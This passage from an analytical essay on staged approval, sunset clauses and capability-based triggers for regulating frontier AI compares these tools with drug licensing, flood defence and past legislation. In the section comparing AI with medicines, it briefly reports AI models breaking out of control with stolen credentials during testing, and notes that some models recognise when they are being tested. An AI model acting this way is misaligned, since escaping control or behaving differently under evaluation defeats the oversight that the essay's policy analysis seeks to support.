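| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 95% |

AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine had a harm too rare for its trials to be likely to detect. About 12,000 people had received the vaccine in the trials that British regulators reviewed in December 2020. By the rule of three, a harm that never appeared in those trials could still affect up to 1 in 4,000 recipients. The vaccine turned out to cause a dangerous clotting disorder after about 15 in every million first doses, so the expected number of cases in the trials was about 0.2. Doctors noticed the disorder within months because millions of people had been vaccinated, and in April 2021 British officials began to steer younger adults towards other vaccines.

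Larger trials do not solve the problem if the harm takes time to appear. In the study that led Merck to withdraw the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, 46 patients on the drug had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, against 26 on placebo. The difference emerged only after 18 months of use, so a one-year trial would have missed it. Vioxx had been on sale for five years when Merck withdrew it.

### Widening access as evidence arrives

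Under the traditional system, patients outside the trials wait for years and then nearly everyone gains access at once. In 2012 Hans-Georg Eichler of the European Medicines Agency, Kenneth Oye and colleagues proposed a more gradual approach, which they called adaptive licensing. The regulator would first license a drug for a narrow group, such as patients with no good alternative, while the company continued its trials and collected data on the people treated. The regulator would then widen, narrow or end the licence. The agency piloted the idea from 2014 to 2016.

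Early access is harder to end than to grant. Since 1992 the FDA has approved some drugs on preliminary evidence, on condition that the company runs further trials. In 2011 it approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, on these terms. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, and the agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal in 2020. The manufacturer objected, and Makena stayed on the market until April 2023. The company could keep selling the drug without proving its case again until the agency won the argument for withdrawal.

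Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, proposed limiting both the duration of early approval and the quantity sold. While phase 3 was under way, a company would hold a temporary licence to treat a limited number of patients, and the regulator would reset the limit as results came in. To choose the limit, Manski used the minimax regret rule. Suppose the new drug could be better than the existing one by up to G per patient, or worse by up to L. If a share d of patients receives it, the regret is (1 − d)G if the drug is better and dL if it is worse. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives

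d = G/(G + L)

If a disease has 1,000 patients a year, and a drug could save anywhere from 30 fewer to 10 more of them than the existing treatment, a quarter of patients should receive it. That share minimizes the largest possible regret, which is 7.5 lives, compared with 10 if nobody receives the drug and 30 if everyone does. If a year of data narrows the range to between 10 fewer and 10 more, the share rises to half. If the range then becomes 2 fewer to 8 more, the share rises to 80 percent. Once the whole range is above zero, everyone should receive the drug.

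Patients with the same illness would receive different treatments, which many people would consider unfair. Manski replies that if doctors allocate the drug at random, everyone has the same chance beforehand, and the allocation also produces good evidence. A more practical difficulty is that drug regulators do not normally control how much of an approved product a company sells. The formula also assumes that harm grows in proportion to the share of people treated, which is reasonable for most pills.

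### Approval, withdrawal and liability

The companies that profit from a product usually run its trials. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) compares three ways for society to influence how much research a company does and when it launches or withdraws a product. In their model, the product is either good or bad. Research before launch costs money and gradually reveals which it is. Use after launch provides more evidence but causes harm if the product is bad.

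A planner acting for society would track the probability that the product is good and make decisions at three thresholds. The planner abandons the product if the probability falls to a low threshold during research, and launches it if the probability rises to a high one. After launch, the planner withdraws the product if the probability falls to a third threshold between the other two. Without regulation, the company would launch at once and never withdraw, because customers cannot tell good products from bad and its income is the same either way.

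Liability changes this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the product is worth 100 a year to society if it is good and −200 if it is bad, and the company earns 60 in both cases. The other 40 goes to people who do not pay for the product, such as those whom a vaccine protects indirectly. If courts charge the company 260 for each year a bad product is on sale, it earns 60 from a good product and loses 200 on a bad one. It bears all the harm but receives only part of the benefit, so it abandons promising products too early and withdraws good ones too readily. If courts charge 180 instead, the company's payoffs are 60 and −120, in the same ratio as society's 100 and −200, and it withdraws at the right time. But its research costs are unchanged while its stakes are only 60 percent of society's, so it does too little research. Liability gives the ideal result only if the company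 captures the whole benefit.

If an agency can order withdrawal but there is no liability, a company whose product is withdrawn loses future sales but pays nothing for past harm. The company does more research than it would under a liability rule that leads to withdrawal at the same point. An agency that can also veto the launch can always do at least as well, so withdrawal alone is best only where prior approval is impossible or too expensive. The model does not include the cost of prior approval.

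Under prior approval, the agency decides on launch and withdrawal, but the company still decides how long to continue its research. If the outside benefit is small, the company persists too long with poor products, since it would profit from a mistaken approval. If the outside benefit is large, it gives up too soon. Henry and colleagues conclude that liability works better than approval when the outside benefit is small, but worse when it is large. If society can combine the tools, it should keep some liability when the outside benefit is below a certain level. Above that level, it should drop liability and make its approval and withdrawal standards more lenient, to encourage companies to keep doing research.

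They find a similar pattern in existing rules. Regulation of ordinary consumer goods relies mainly on liability. New drugs take an average of twelve years from the start of laboratory testing to approval, and liability is rare. Aircraft fall in between, with serious liability and lighter certification than drugs. Regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX 394 days after its first flight, and government auditors found that one manufacturer had approved 90 percent of the design decisions for its own aircraft. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, which is a reason to be cautious about leniency. The model explains why regulators might be lenient, but it does not show that they chose the right degree of leniency.

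The model assumes that bad news accumulates gradually after launch. Applied mechanically to frontier AI, which could bring large benefits that its developers do not capture, it would imply lenient approval and no liability. Henry and colleagues also consider a variant in which the harm arrives as one adverse event. Until that event, everyone grows more confident that the product is good, so nobody withdraws it, and only approval and liability can influence the company before the harm occurs. If the harm would exceed the company's total assets, liability is a much weaker deterrent, and most of the protection has to come from the approval decision.

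### Stages for AI systems

The closest AI equivalent of a drug licence is in medical devices, again under the FDA. Retraining on new data may improve software that reads scans or predicts illness, but a change that could affect safety or effectiveness would normally require a new application. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. The plan describes the intended changes, the data and tests for each, and the risks they might bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, as long as each version passes the agreed tests.

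Suppose a program detects strokes on brain scans, and the manufacturer's plan allows retraining on scans from additional hospitals. A new version that misses more strokes than the agreed limit may not go into use, and a version meant to detect tumours needs a new application. The agency can refuse the plan, but once it approves the plan, the manufacturer checks its own updates. This works because both sides can specify in advance what the software is for and what counts as an error, which nobody can do as completely for a general-purpose model.

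Developers of frontier models often limit early releases themselves. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in four successively larger versions over nine months and looked for misuse between releases. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies in April 2026 and launched two successors in June, according to Neowin's *Anthropic pulls Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US export control order*. Claude Fable 5 was for general users and had strict safeguards, while Mythos 5 was for work in cybersecurity and biology and had fewer safeguards.

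A limited release shows how real customers use a model and where its safeguards fail, but two months of it provide little evidence about slow harms. In the calculation of past exposure above, two months without observed harm lower a 20 percent probability of such harm only to 19.5 percent if the mean delay is five years. The developer also decides whether to move to the next stage, sometimes by thresholds it has set for itself, and it loses revenue if it doesn't.

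### The US vetting order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that adds a government-run stage. Officials develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers who volunteer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners.

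Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI" and that a May draft allowed up to 90 days. The final order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance, so on paper the government may test a model but cannot refuse its release.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used export controls to stop a release. It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic cut off all its customers to ensure compliance (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after the company had added safeguards (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*). OpenAI's GPT-5.6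 also appeared to be available only to a small group of American companies at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) took this as proof of a de facto preapproval regime. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress on the other side of politics, reached much the same conclusion.

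The June episode is good evidence that a government can recall a hosted model quickly. Anthropic switched the models off on the day it received the order, while the FDA needed almost four years after the failed trial to remove Makena. The episode is weaker evidence for staged approval, because nobody had decided in advance what would justify stopping or resuming a release. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration finalised its vetting framework in August but had still not published it in mid-October. Keeping the test questions secret is understandable, because publishing them could help attackers or let developers train for the test. Secrecy about the procedure is harder to justify, because outsiders cannot tell whether a model passed or officials gave way. The test also covers only cyberattacks, so a pass is no evidence about biological weapons or loss of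 control.

### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, companies test new products for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with relaxed rules. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) traces the idea to the British government's chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, who modelled it on clinical trials. Britain's financial regulator opened the first sandbox in 2016, for financial technology. The EU's AI Act requires member states to provide sandboxes for AI.

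The European sandbox relaxes few rules. Companies that follow the authority's guidance in good faith avoid administrative fines, but they remain liable for damage to third parties. Ahern notes that the Act's other duties still apply, and that a company leaving the sandbox gets no presumption that its system complies. Authorities can suspend a test if they find serious risks that cannot be reduced, but they cannot use the sandbox to keep a product off the market, because participation is voluntary and a company can prepare for sale without it.

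Sandboxes could still teach regulators a lot. Each national authority must report every year to the EU's AI Office on incidents and lessons learned, which would help fill the gap in independent evidence that weakens the Act's planned reviews. But hardly any of that evidence exists yet. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the national governments agreed to move the deadline for opening sandboxes from August 2026 to August 2027, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*. Only one of the 27 member states had one running at the time. Evidence from finance is also limited. Participants in the British sandbox raised more capital than comparable firms, which shows that investors liked the scheme but doesn't show that it made products safer.

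| Scheme | Evidence from the stage | Who may refuse the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | Controlled comparisons in growing numbers of people | FDA |
| Change control plans | Tests agreed in advance, for each new version | FDA for the plan, the manufacturer for updates within it |
| Limited releases | Usage records and reports from early customers | Developer |
| US vetting of models | Classified tests of cyber abilities | Developer on paper, though the government has used export controls |
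| EU sandboxes | Supervised tests and annual reports | Authority can stop the test, but not a company that stays outside |

### Does the comparison with medicines hold?

A drug company can prevent most further harm from a dangerous drug by no longer shipping it, but a developer cannot withdraw a model's weights once they are published. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, analyse activities that are hard to undo and whose effects become known only after they have begun. They ask when a regulator should promise never to reopen its decision. Published weights are an extreme case, because reopening the decision would achieve little whatever the regulator had promised.

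The natural reply is to make publishing a model's weights the last stage, after a period in which the developer offers the model only through its own servers. The US framework would instead exempt open-weight models, according to three people familiar with it who spoke to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) for *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. A defender of the exemption could point out that open models are less capable than the best closed ones, so a closed model of similar ability has usually been in public use already. That experience is useful, but it comes from a model whose safeguards users could not remove.

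A drug in a laboratory harms nobody outside it, so a regulator loses little by waiting until the company wants to test it on people. An AI model can do damage before its developer asks to release it, and a check at that point would have come too late to prevent four incidents disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI was still testing its models, with some safeguards switched off, when they broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials (ABC News, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, 2026). Anthropic later disclosed three similar incidents (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

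AI regulators could follow the FDA, whose first 30-day check comes before the first human dose, long before any sale. The equivalent would be a check before a developer lets a new model act on its own inside the company. This would be more intrusive than vetting releases, because developers produce many versions of a model during training, and officials would have to decide which of them needed a check and verify that none had skipped it.

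Small trials are also less informative about AI than about drugs when the harm requires an adversary. Suppose one user in 100,000 would try to make a weapon. A trial with 10,000 ordinary users has about a 10 percent chance of including such a person, while a release to 100 million would include about 1,000. A trial with carefully chosen partners is even less likely to include one. Other harms appear only at scale, such as when thousands of firms run software with the same flaw. The rule of three assumes that cases are independent, but copies of one model are not, because they share the same flaws.

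Developers can compensate by hiring people to attack the model before real adversaries do. They can also run far more tests than an ordinary drug trial could. Three million independent runs without a failure would put the plausible failure rate below one in a million. That result applies only to situations like those in the test, and some models can recognise when they are being tested.

The hardest difference to answer is the size of the possible loss. TGN1412 could injure only the six men who took it, but a model that helped one person start an epidemic could kill millions during a trial with a hundred users. This undermines Manski's formula. With the payoffs of the earlier release example, and harm proportional to use, the formula allows 9 percent of full use. But if any use could cause the whole loss, the largest regret is 1,000 for every level of use above zero and 100 for no use, so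 minimizing the largest regret means allowing no use.

Stages can still help if they limit what a model can do as well as how many people use it, for example by withholding its knowledge of pathogens or its access to the internet. The limits have to hold, which the Hugging Face attack shows nobody can take for granted. But they need not be perfect. In the same example, with a 5 percent probability of danger, immediate release was worth 45 on average. Suppose instead that the company begins with a limited release, which costs 10 in delay if the system is safe. If the system is dangerous, there is a probability w that the danger shows itself in a form that people can stop at a cost of 20. Otherwise the full loss of 1,000 follows. The average payoff is

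0.95 × 90 − 0.05 × [20w + 1,000(1 − w)] = 35.5 + 49w

so the limited release is better than immediate release if w is above about 19 percent. If the loss is 10,000, immediate release is a bad choice in any case, and the limited release is better than no release only if w is above 83 percent. Drug regulators can draw on decades of trials to judge how often dangerous products reveal themselves early. AI regulators have a few recent incidents in which the damage was survivable, and these give no indication of how many dangers would first appear in a form that was not.

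## Rules that expire

The FDA's approval of Makena had no end date, so the agency had to win its case for withdrawal before sales stopped. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless somebody renews it, so the people who want to keep the rule have to argue for it. Legislators have attached such clauses to taxes, police powers and whole agencies, and more recently to bills on AI.

### Who has to act

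In the United States, repealing a federal law normally takes the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, and so does renewing one that is about to expire. Any one of the three can therefore keep a permanent law in force or let a temporary one expire by refusing to agree.

Suppose three decision-makers must all agree to renew or repeal a rule, and each independently has a 70 percent chance of favouring it. A permanent rule then survives an attempt at repeal 97 percent of the time, while a temporary rule is renewed only 34 percent of the time. If the three always agreed with each other, both figures would be 70 percent, so the expiry date matters most when power is divided.

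In 1789 the First Congress debated whether a tax on imports should expire. Elbridge Gerry warned that without an end date the president or a single house could block repeal, and Congress included one. Gersen (2007) recounts this debate in *Temporary Legislation* and points out that the only formal difference between temporary and permanent laws is whether they lapse if nobody acts. Opponents accept a temporary rule more readily and have little reason to spend effort on repealing it, so the contest moves to its final year. Gersen found no general answer to which kind of law takes legislators more effort in total.

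If a legislature misses a sunset date, the rule expires. That makes the date hard to ignore, but nobody has to examine any evidence, and legislators can renew a law by changing one number in it. A review clause requires someone to re-examine the rule, but the rule stays in force if the review is late, as happened with five of the six American air quality standards.

### Trying a rule in order to compare

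Experimental legislation applies a rule to some people or places, or for a limited time, so that officials can compare results with and without it. An ordinary sunset clause doesn't allow this comparison, because the rule applies to everyone until it expires.

In *The Innovation State* (2015), the legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás recommends experimental rules for fast-changing industries, and sunset clauses for provisions that new technology may soon make obsolete. Ranchordás would sometimes delay regulation until more is known, and would use "sunrise" clauses to set out the safety measures required of a risky technology when it arrives. Ranchordás argues that regulators who are unsure which rules suit an innovation should lean towards allowing it, unless their doubts concern public health or safety. Concern about an AI catastrophe is a doubt about safety, so the argument for lenient experiments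 does not cover it.

Even a careful experiment can mislead, because people respond differently to a rule they expect to end. Gersen notes that they may rush to use a temporary benefit and may put off costly changes that a temporary duty requires. Suppose an AI developer could install safeguards for 30 or pay fines of 10 a year. If the rule is permanent, the safeguards cost less than the fines after three years. If the rule lasts two years, the developer saves money by paying 20 in fines. A legislature that saw few developers complying might conclude that the rule did not work and let it lapse, even though a permanent version would have succeeded.

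Good results do not guarantee renewal either. In 1987 New York began an experiment with cameras in courtrooms. A committee that reviewed it ten years later recommended making the cameras permanent, but the legislature let the law expire.

### What legislators do when the date arrives

Gersen found no comprehensive study of how often Congress renews expiring laws or how closely it examines them, and individual cases vary widely. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. It let a tax break for group legal services expire in 1992, and it substantially changed the Superfund programme for cleaning up toxic waste when renewing it in 1986. A ban on certain assault weapons lapsed in 2004 after ten years, although some members had proposed making it permanent. An expiry date can also have no effect, as with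 the Endangered Species Act, whose spending authority ran out in 1992 but which Congress has continued to fund.

From 1976, about half the American states ran a larger trial, passing laws that closed agencies unless legislators renewed them after a review. One study found that Tennessee legislators reviewed agencies more often as a result. But the reviews took a lot of work, and one critic, Guido Calabresi, wrote that they had abolished only trivial regulations. Enthusiasm soon faded. More recently, Jones and Quandt, in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, found the most consistent gains where whole agencies faced expiry. Expiry dates for individual rules helped only if legislators seriously reviewed the rules and the rules lapsed by default. Jones and Quandt measured economic performance, so their results don't show whether expiry makes people safer.

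Kysar (2011) argues that sunset clauses tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. The surveillance powers of the USA PATRIOT Act partly support that view. Congress passed the Act six weeks after the attacks of September 2001 and set about half of its new powers to expire at the end of 2005. After an intense debate, it renewed most of them in March 2006 and made 14 permanent. Two kept an expiry date, including section 215, which allowed investigators to demand business records. Congress extended both four times between December 2009 and May 2011 without changing them, once as part of a defence spending bill.

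All that time, the National Security Agency was using section 215 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public and many legislators did not know this until a contractor, Edward Snowden, leaked it in June 2013. Seven weeks later, opponents in the House tried to cut off the programme's funding and lost by 217 votes to 205. In January 2014 an independent federal board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

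The powers came up for renewal again on 1 June 2015, and this time they lapsed. A law restored them a day later and ended the bulk collection. Opponents had failed to win a majority against the programme in 2013, but now they could refuse to renew it. In March 2020 the powers lapsed again because the two houses could not agree on new terms.

Legislators learned nothing from the expiry dates of 2009 to 2011 because the important facts were secret. The 2015 date mattered because the evidence had already come out by accident. AI developers hold most of the evidence about their systems, so without a duty to disclose it, a renewal vote on AI rules could be as uninformed as the early extensions.

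### Expiring restrictions and expiring permissions

An expiring restriction bans or limits an activity until a set date, after which it may go ahead if nobody acts. An expiring permission allows an activity until a set date, after which it must stop if nobody acts. When legislators are deadlocked, an expiring restriction may let a harmful activity go ahead, while an expiring permission may stop a safe one.

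In the earlier release example, releasing a dangerous system causes a loss of 1,000. Suppose that a wrongly stopped safe system later goes back into use, so only 20 in benefits is lost. If p is the probability of danger, the expected loss from deadlock is 1,000p under an expiring restriction and 20(1 − p) under an expiring permission. The permission therefore has the lower expected loss if p is above about 2 percent. If a dangerous release causes a loss of 10,000, the threshold falls to about 0.2 percent. These thresholds are low because a mistaken stop is easier to reverse than a catastrophe. Anyone who puts p below the threshold is right, on that estimate, to prefer the restriction.

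Rare harms also distort the debate about renewal. Suppose a restriction halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is then 97.5 percent with the restriction and 95 percent without it. Legislators will almost certainly see no catastrophe in either case, so supporters of the restriction will have to win the renewal vote without visible evidence that it worked. If they have an 80 percent chance of winning each vote, the restriction has an 11 percent chance of surviving ten renewals.

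An expiring permit is not much use if legislators take years without a catastrophe as proof of safety. If an activity has a 1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe and its permit is renewed automatically every five years, the chance of a catastrophe within fifty years is about 39 percent.

A permission that expires gives developers a reason to provide evidence, because they lose it unless it is renewed. Under a restriction that expires, the same developers gain from delay and confusion. This difference matters when firms know more than legislators. Gersen adds that firms have a reason to be honest if they must return to the same legislators later, because legislators can punish those that misled them.

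Permissions have their own weaknesses, because customers come to depend on the activity and governments dislike stopping it. The European Union approves pesticides for limited periods, and its approval of the weedkiller glyphosate was due to end in December 2022. The safety assessment was late, so the European Commission extended the approval for a year. In 2023 the member states twice failed to reach the required majority for or against renewal. EU law then left the decision to the Commission, which renewed the approval for ten years. Inaction therefore kept the product on sale despite the expiry date.

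An expiring permission also protects people only if the activity can be stopped when it expires. A developer with a two-year licence to offer a model through its own servers can stop when the licence ends, but a two-year licence to publish the weights is effectively permanent because others can keep using their copies.

### Moratoria with a research programme

A moratorium is a temporary ban, usually justified on the grounds that society will learn something in the meantime. As the option-value models showed, waiting is worth little if nobody does the research. Even if researchers are working on the question, the ban may expire before they settle it. If they have a 20 percent chance of settling it each year, they will do so within a two-year moratorium 36 percent of the time and within a five-year one 67 percent of the time.

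In 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops, and the government funded a national research programme on the crops' benefits and risks. Parliament extended the ban in 2010 while the research continued. In 2012 the programme reported no evidence that the crops harmed health or the environment. Parliament extended the ban again that year, in 2017 and in 2021. Many farmers and shoppers did not want the crops anyway, so the research addressed only part of the dispute.

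In October 2014 the United States government paused funding, with no fixed end date, for certain experiments that could make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. It commissioned a study of the risks and benefits and asked its biosecurity advisers for recommendations. Officials lifted the pause in December 2017, when they had a procedure ready for reviewing such projects one by one. A fixed end date would have put more pressure on them to finish the procedure, but it might also have let the experiments restart before the procedure was ready.

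Another problem with a fixed-term moratorium on AI releases is that developers, if they could keep training models, might release several generations on the day it ended. That would leave a larger legacy of past exposure than spreading the same releases over several years. Following the moratorium with staged approval would avoid this jump.

### Expiry dates in American AI bills

The best-known American AI policy rules with expiry dates limit what governments may do. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, longer than the time since the first GPT model appeared in 2018. The Center for American Progress (2025) distinguishes such a moratorium, which pauses state authority, from federal preemption, which replaces state law with federal law. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, opponents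 objected that the proposal would replace state laws with nothing. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

A temporary limit on the states' power to regulate AI temporarily lets developers do things the states might otherwise forbid. If Congress does nothing, the limit expires and the states regain their powers, but any harm done in the meantime remains.

In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill with a shorter term. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft too weak. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office states that the limits on state laws about AI model development would expire three years after enactment. It mentions no expiry for the draft's federal duties on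 transparency and audits, but Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reported that those duties would expire as well. If so, a deadlock in Congress would end the federal duties on the day the states regained their powers, leaving a gap until the states passed new laws.

The summary does not connect the three years to any study of whether the limits had made AI more or less safe, though it does mention a required report on federal rules that hold back AI innovation. Barring every state at once would also prevent the comparison that experimental legislation relies on, since no state could try a stricter rule on model development while others did not.

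In July the same two members and four colleagues introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives. Its limits on state law cover fewer subjects, mainly disclosure, outside audits and incident reports concerning catastrophic risk. Whitford (2026), in *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*, describes the change as a response to critics. But the limits have no expiry date, so states that wanted their powers back would have to persuade Congress to repeal the limits. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in committee.

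The bill does put expiry dates on emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order lapses within 45 days, and the Secretary cannot reissue it on the same facts. A final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it, for up to 90 days at a time, with a new written finding based on current facts. Keeping a model suspended for nearly a year would take a final order and three renewals.

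These orders expire, so a distracted or understaffed department would let a dangerous model back into use by missing a deadline. The bill also makes such orders the only means by which federal officials may restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so they could not use another federal power to replace a lapsed order. The short terms are still useful, because they prevent an official who suspends a company's model on weak or political grounds from leaving the order in place indefinitely.

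Congress could reduce the danger by making an order's expiry depend on whether the action it blocks can be undone. An order against a hosted service could lapse after 90 days, because the government could suspend the service again if new evidence emerged. An order against publishing a model's weights could stay in force until the developer showed that publication was safe.

### When expiry leads to learning

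Gersen expects temporary laws to be most useful for learning when the evidence comes from outside the law, as scientific research does. Outside evidence suits rules against rare catastrophes, because a restriction that works produces no visible events. Independent tests of new models and records of smaller incidents would accumulate whether or not a particular restriction was in force.

Legislators also need that evidence before they vote, and it should come from people who don't benefit from the default outcome. A law could require an independent body to publish its findings six months before the expiry date. If the findings were late, a restriction on irreversible steps could continue for a short fixed period, so nobody could end the restriction by obstructing the study. A separate vote on renewal would help too, since a renewal clause in a large spending bill gets little attention.

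A rule's term should allow time for the research, but the technology may change faster than the research can be done. Three years is a short time for establishing whether a hidden harm exists, but AI models change a great deal in that time. Regulators could ease this conflict by revising the technical details every year while letting the basic restriction or permission run for longer.

Evidence cannot settle a disagreement about how much risk to accept. Legislators who pass a temporary rule can check whether they have that kind of disagreement by stating which results would lead them to renew the rule and which would lead them to end it. If they cannot name any, renewal will depend mostly on who holds the majority when the rule expires.

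## Triggers fixed in advance and the time they must allow

Unlike a sunset clause, which takes effect on a set date, a trigger takes effect when a specified condition is observed. It needs a measurable indicator, a threshold on that indicator, an agreed action, and a person or body bound to take it.

Proposals for AI often omit either the trigger or the action it would require. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, suggests two observable conditions that would give planners reason to revise their assumptions about the pace of AI: AI systems complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or they substantially automate more than half of AI research. Neither condition would oblige anybody to restrict anything. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model, but it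 sets no measurement that would oblige the Secretary to act.

### Counting back from the flood

After a flood in 1953, Britain took 30 years to plan and build the Thames Barrier and related defences for London. Engineers estimated the Barrier's useful life at 60 years, using climate assumptions from the early 1970s. Another major change to the defences would take 20 to 30 years, according to the German development agency GIZ (2024). If planners waited until the Barrier was inadequate before starting that change, London would be exposed for decades.

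The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan covers flood defence to the end of the century. Ramsbottom and Reeder (2008) describe its method in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*. Planners choose an indicator, such as the sea level at Southend, and the threshold at which the existing defences would no longer be enough. They estimate the lead time, which is how long the next works would take to plan and build. They then project the indicator forward from recent measurements to find when it would reach the threshold, and subtract the lead time. This gives the decision point, the last date on which they can commit to the works and still finish in time. Because the projection is uncertain, they repeat the calculation with the fastest plausible rise and use the earlier date.

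One threshold is 70 closures of the Barrier a year, above which it becomes less reliable. The agreed response is to raise the river walls upstream, so that the Barrier has to close less often.

The agency monitors its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten. According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the first full update moved the deadline for raising the upstream defences from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing a replacement for the Barrier from 2050 to 2040. The new defences have to be working by 2070. The agency also raised its estimate of the time needed to plan the downstream works from 5 years to between 10 and 15, while their deadline stayed at 2040. The latest date to begin planning therefore moved from 2035 to between 2025 and 2030. The review caught this mistake years before planning had to begin because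 the danger was still far away.

In *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018) apply the same reasoning to a whole sequence of actions, known as an adaptation pathway. Each action meets its objective until conditions reach a tipping point. The planners map the possible next actions and count back from each tipping point to find when they must choose. Lead times differ between actions, and so do the deadlines for choosing them. An action that builds on earlier works can start later than one that requires removing them first.

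Haasnoot and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of indicator. An environment signpost, such as sea level, tracks the cause of the problem and often changes earlier and with less random variation. A performance signpost, such as flood damage, tracks the results people care about. It tends to be more convincing and is more closely tied to the duties of the responsible authorities. In AI, tests of a model's abilities are environment signposts and security incidents are performance signposts. The Hugging Face attack probably persuaded more officials than any test score, but a performance signpost for a catastrophe may come too late to be useful.

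### Warning time must exceed response time

In both flood defence and AI regulation, a trigger protects people only if warning time is at least as long as response time. Warning time runs from the first usable warning sign to the last moment when people can still prevent the harm. Response time is how long people need to detect the sign, agree on what it means and act, plus the time the action needs to take effect.

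Suppose an AI model becomes dangerous when some indicator of its ability reaches a level D, and the trigger is at a lower level T. If the indicator doubles every d months, it takes d × log₂(D/T) months to rise from T to D. This is the warning time. If the response takes R months, the condition is

d × log₂(D/T) ≥ R

which gives

T ≤ D × 2^(−R/d)

If the indicator doubles every four months, a response that takes one year requires a trigger at one eighth of the dangerous level, and a response that takes two years requires a trigger at one sixty-fourth.

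If sea level rises by a steady v millimetres a year, a response that takes R years must be triggered vR millimetres below the danger level, so doubling the response time only doubles the margin. Mistakes about response time are much more serious when the indicator grows exponentially. If it grows eightfold a year, a regulator who expects to need one year would set the trigger at one eighth of the dangerous level D. If the response actually took two years, models would be at eight times D when it finished.

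Measurement errors also reduce warning time. If ability doubles every four months, a test that understates it fourfold is two doublings, or eight months, behind. A trigger meant to give a year's warning would then give only four months.

Measured capabilities also rise in jumps, because evaluators usually see models one release at a time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a human expert around five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, could do the same for tasks of about 12 hours. A trigger set at six hours would not have fired until Opus 4.6, at twice the intended level. If capabilities double every four months, that is four months less warning than the trigger's designers had counted on. A regulator who sees only released models should therefore add the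 usual interval between releases to the response time.

### What doubling time to use

The most widely cited measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the 50 percent time horizon. In January, METR (2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled about every seven months over 2019 to 2025 as a whole. Growth has been faster more recently, with METR's plot showing a doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the November 2026 update, some abilities were still improving exponentially.

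The pace could increase again. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR studied the effect of AI on research at Anthropic and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. That study used a different index, so it does not directly give a new doubling time for task length. The last column of the table shows what would follow if the four-month doubling time halved.

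| Response time | Trigger if d is 7 months | Trigger if d is 4 months | Trigger if d is 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% of D | 59% of D | 35% of D |
| 12 months | 30% of D | 12.5% of D | 1.6% of D |
| 24 months | 9% of D | 1.6% of D | 0.02% of D |

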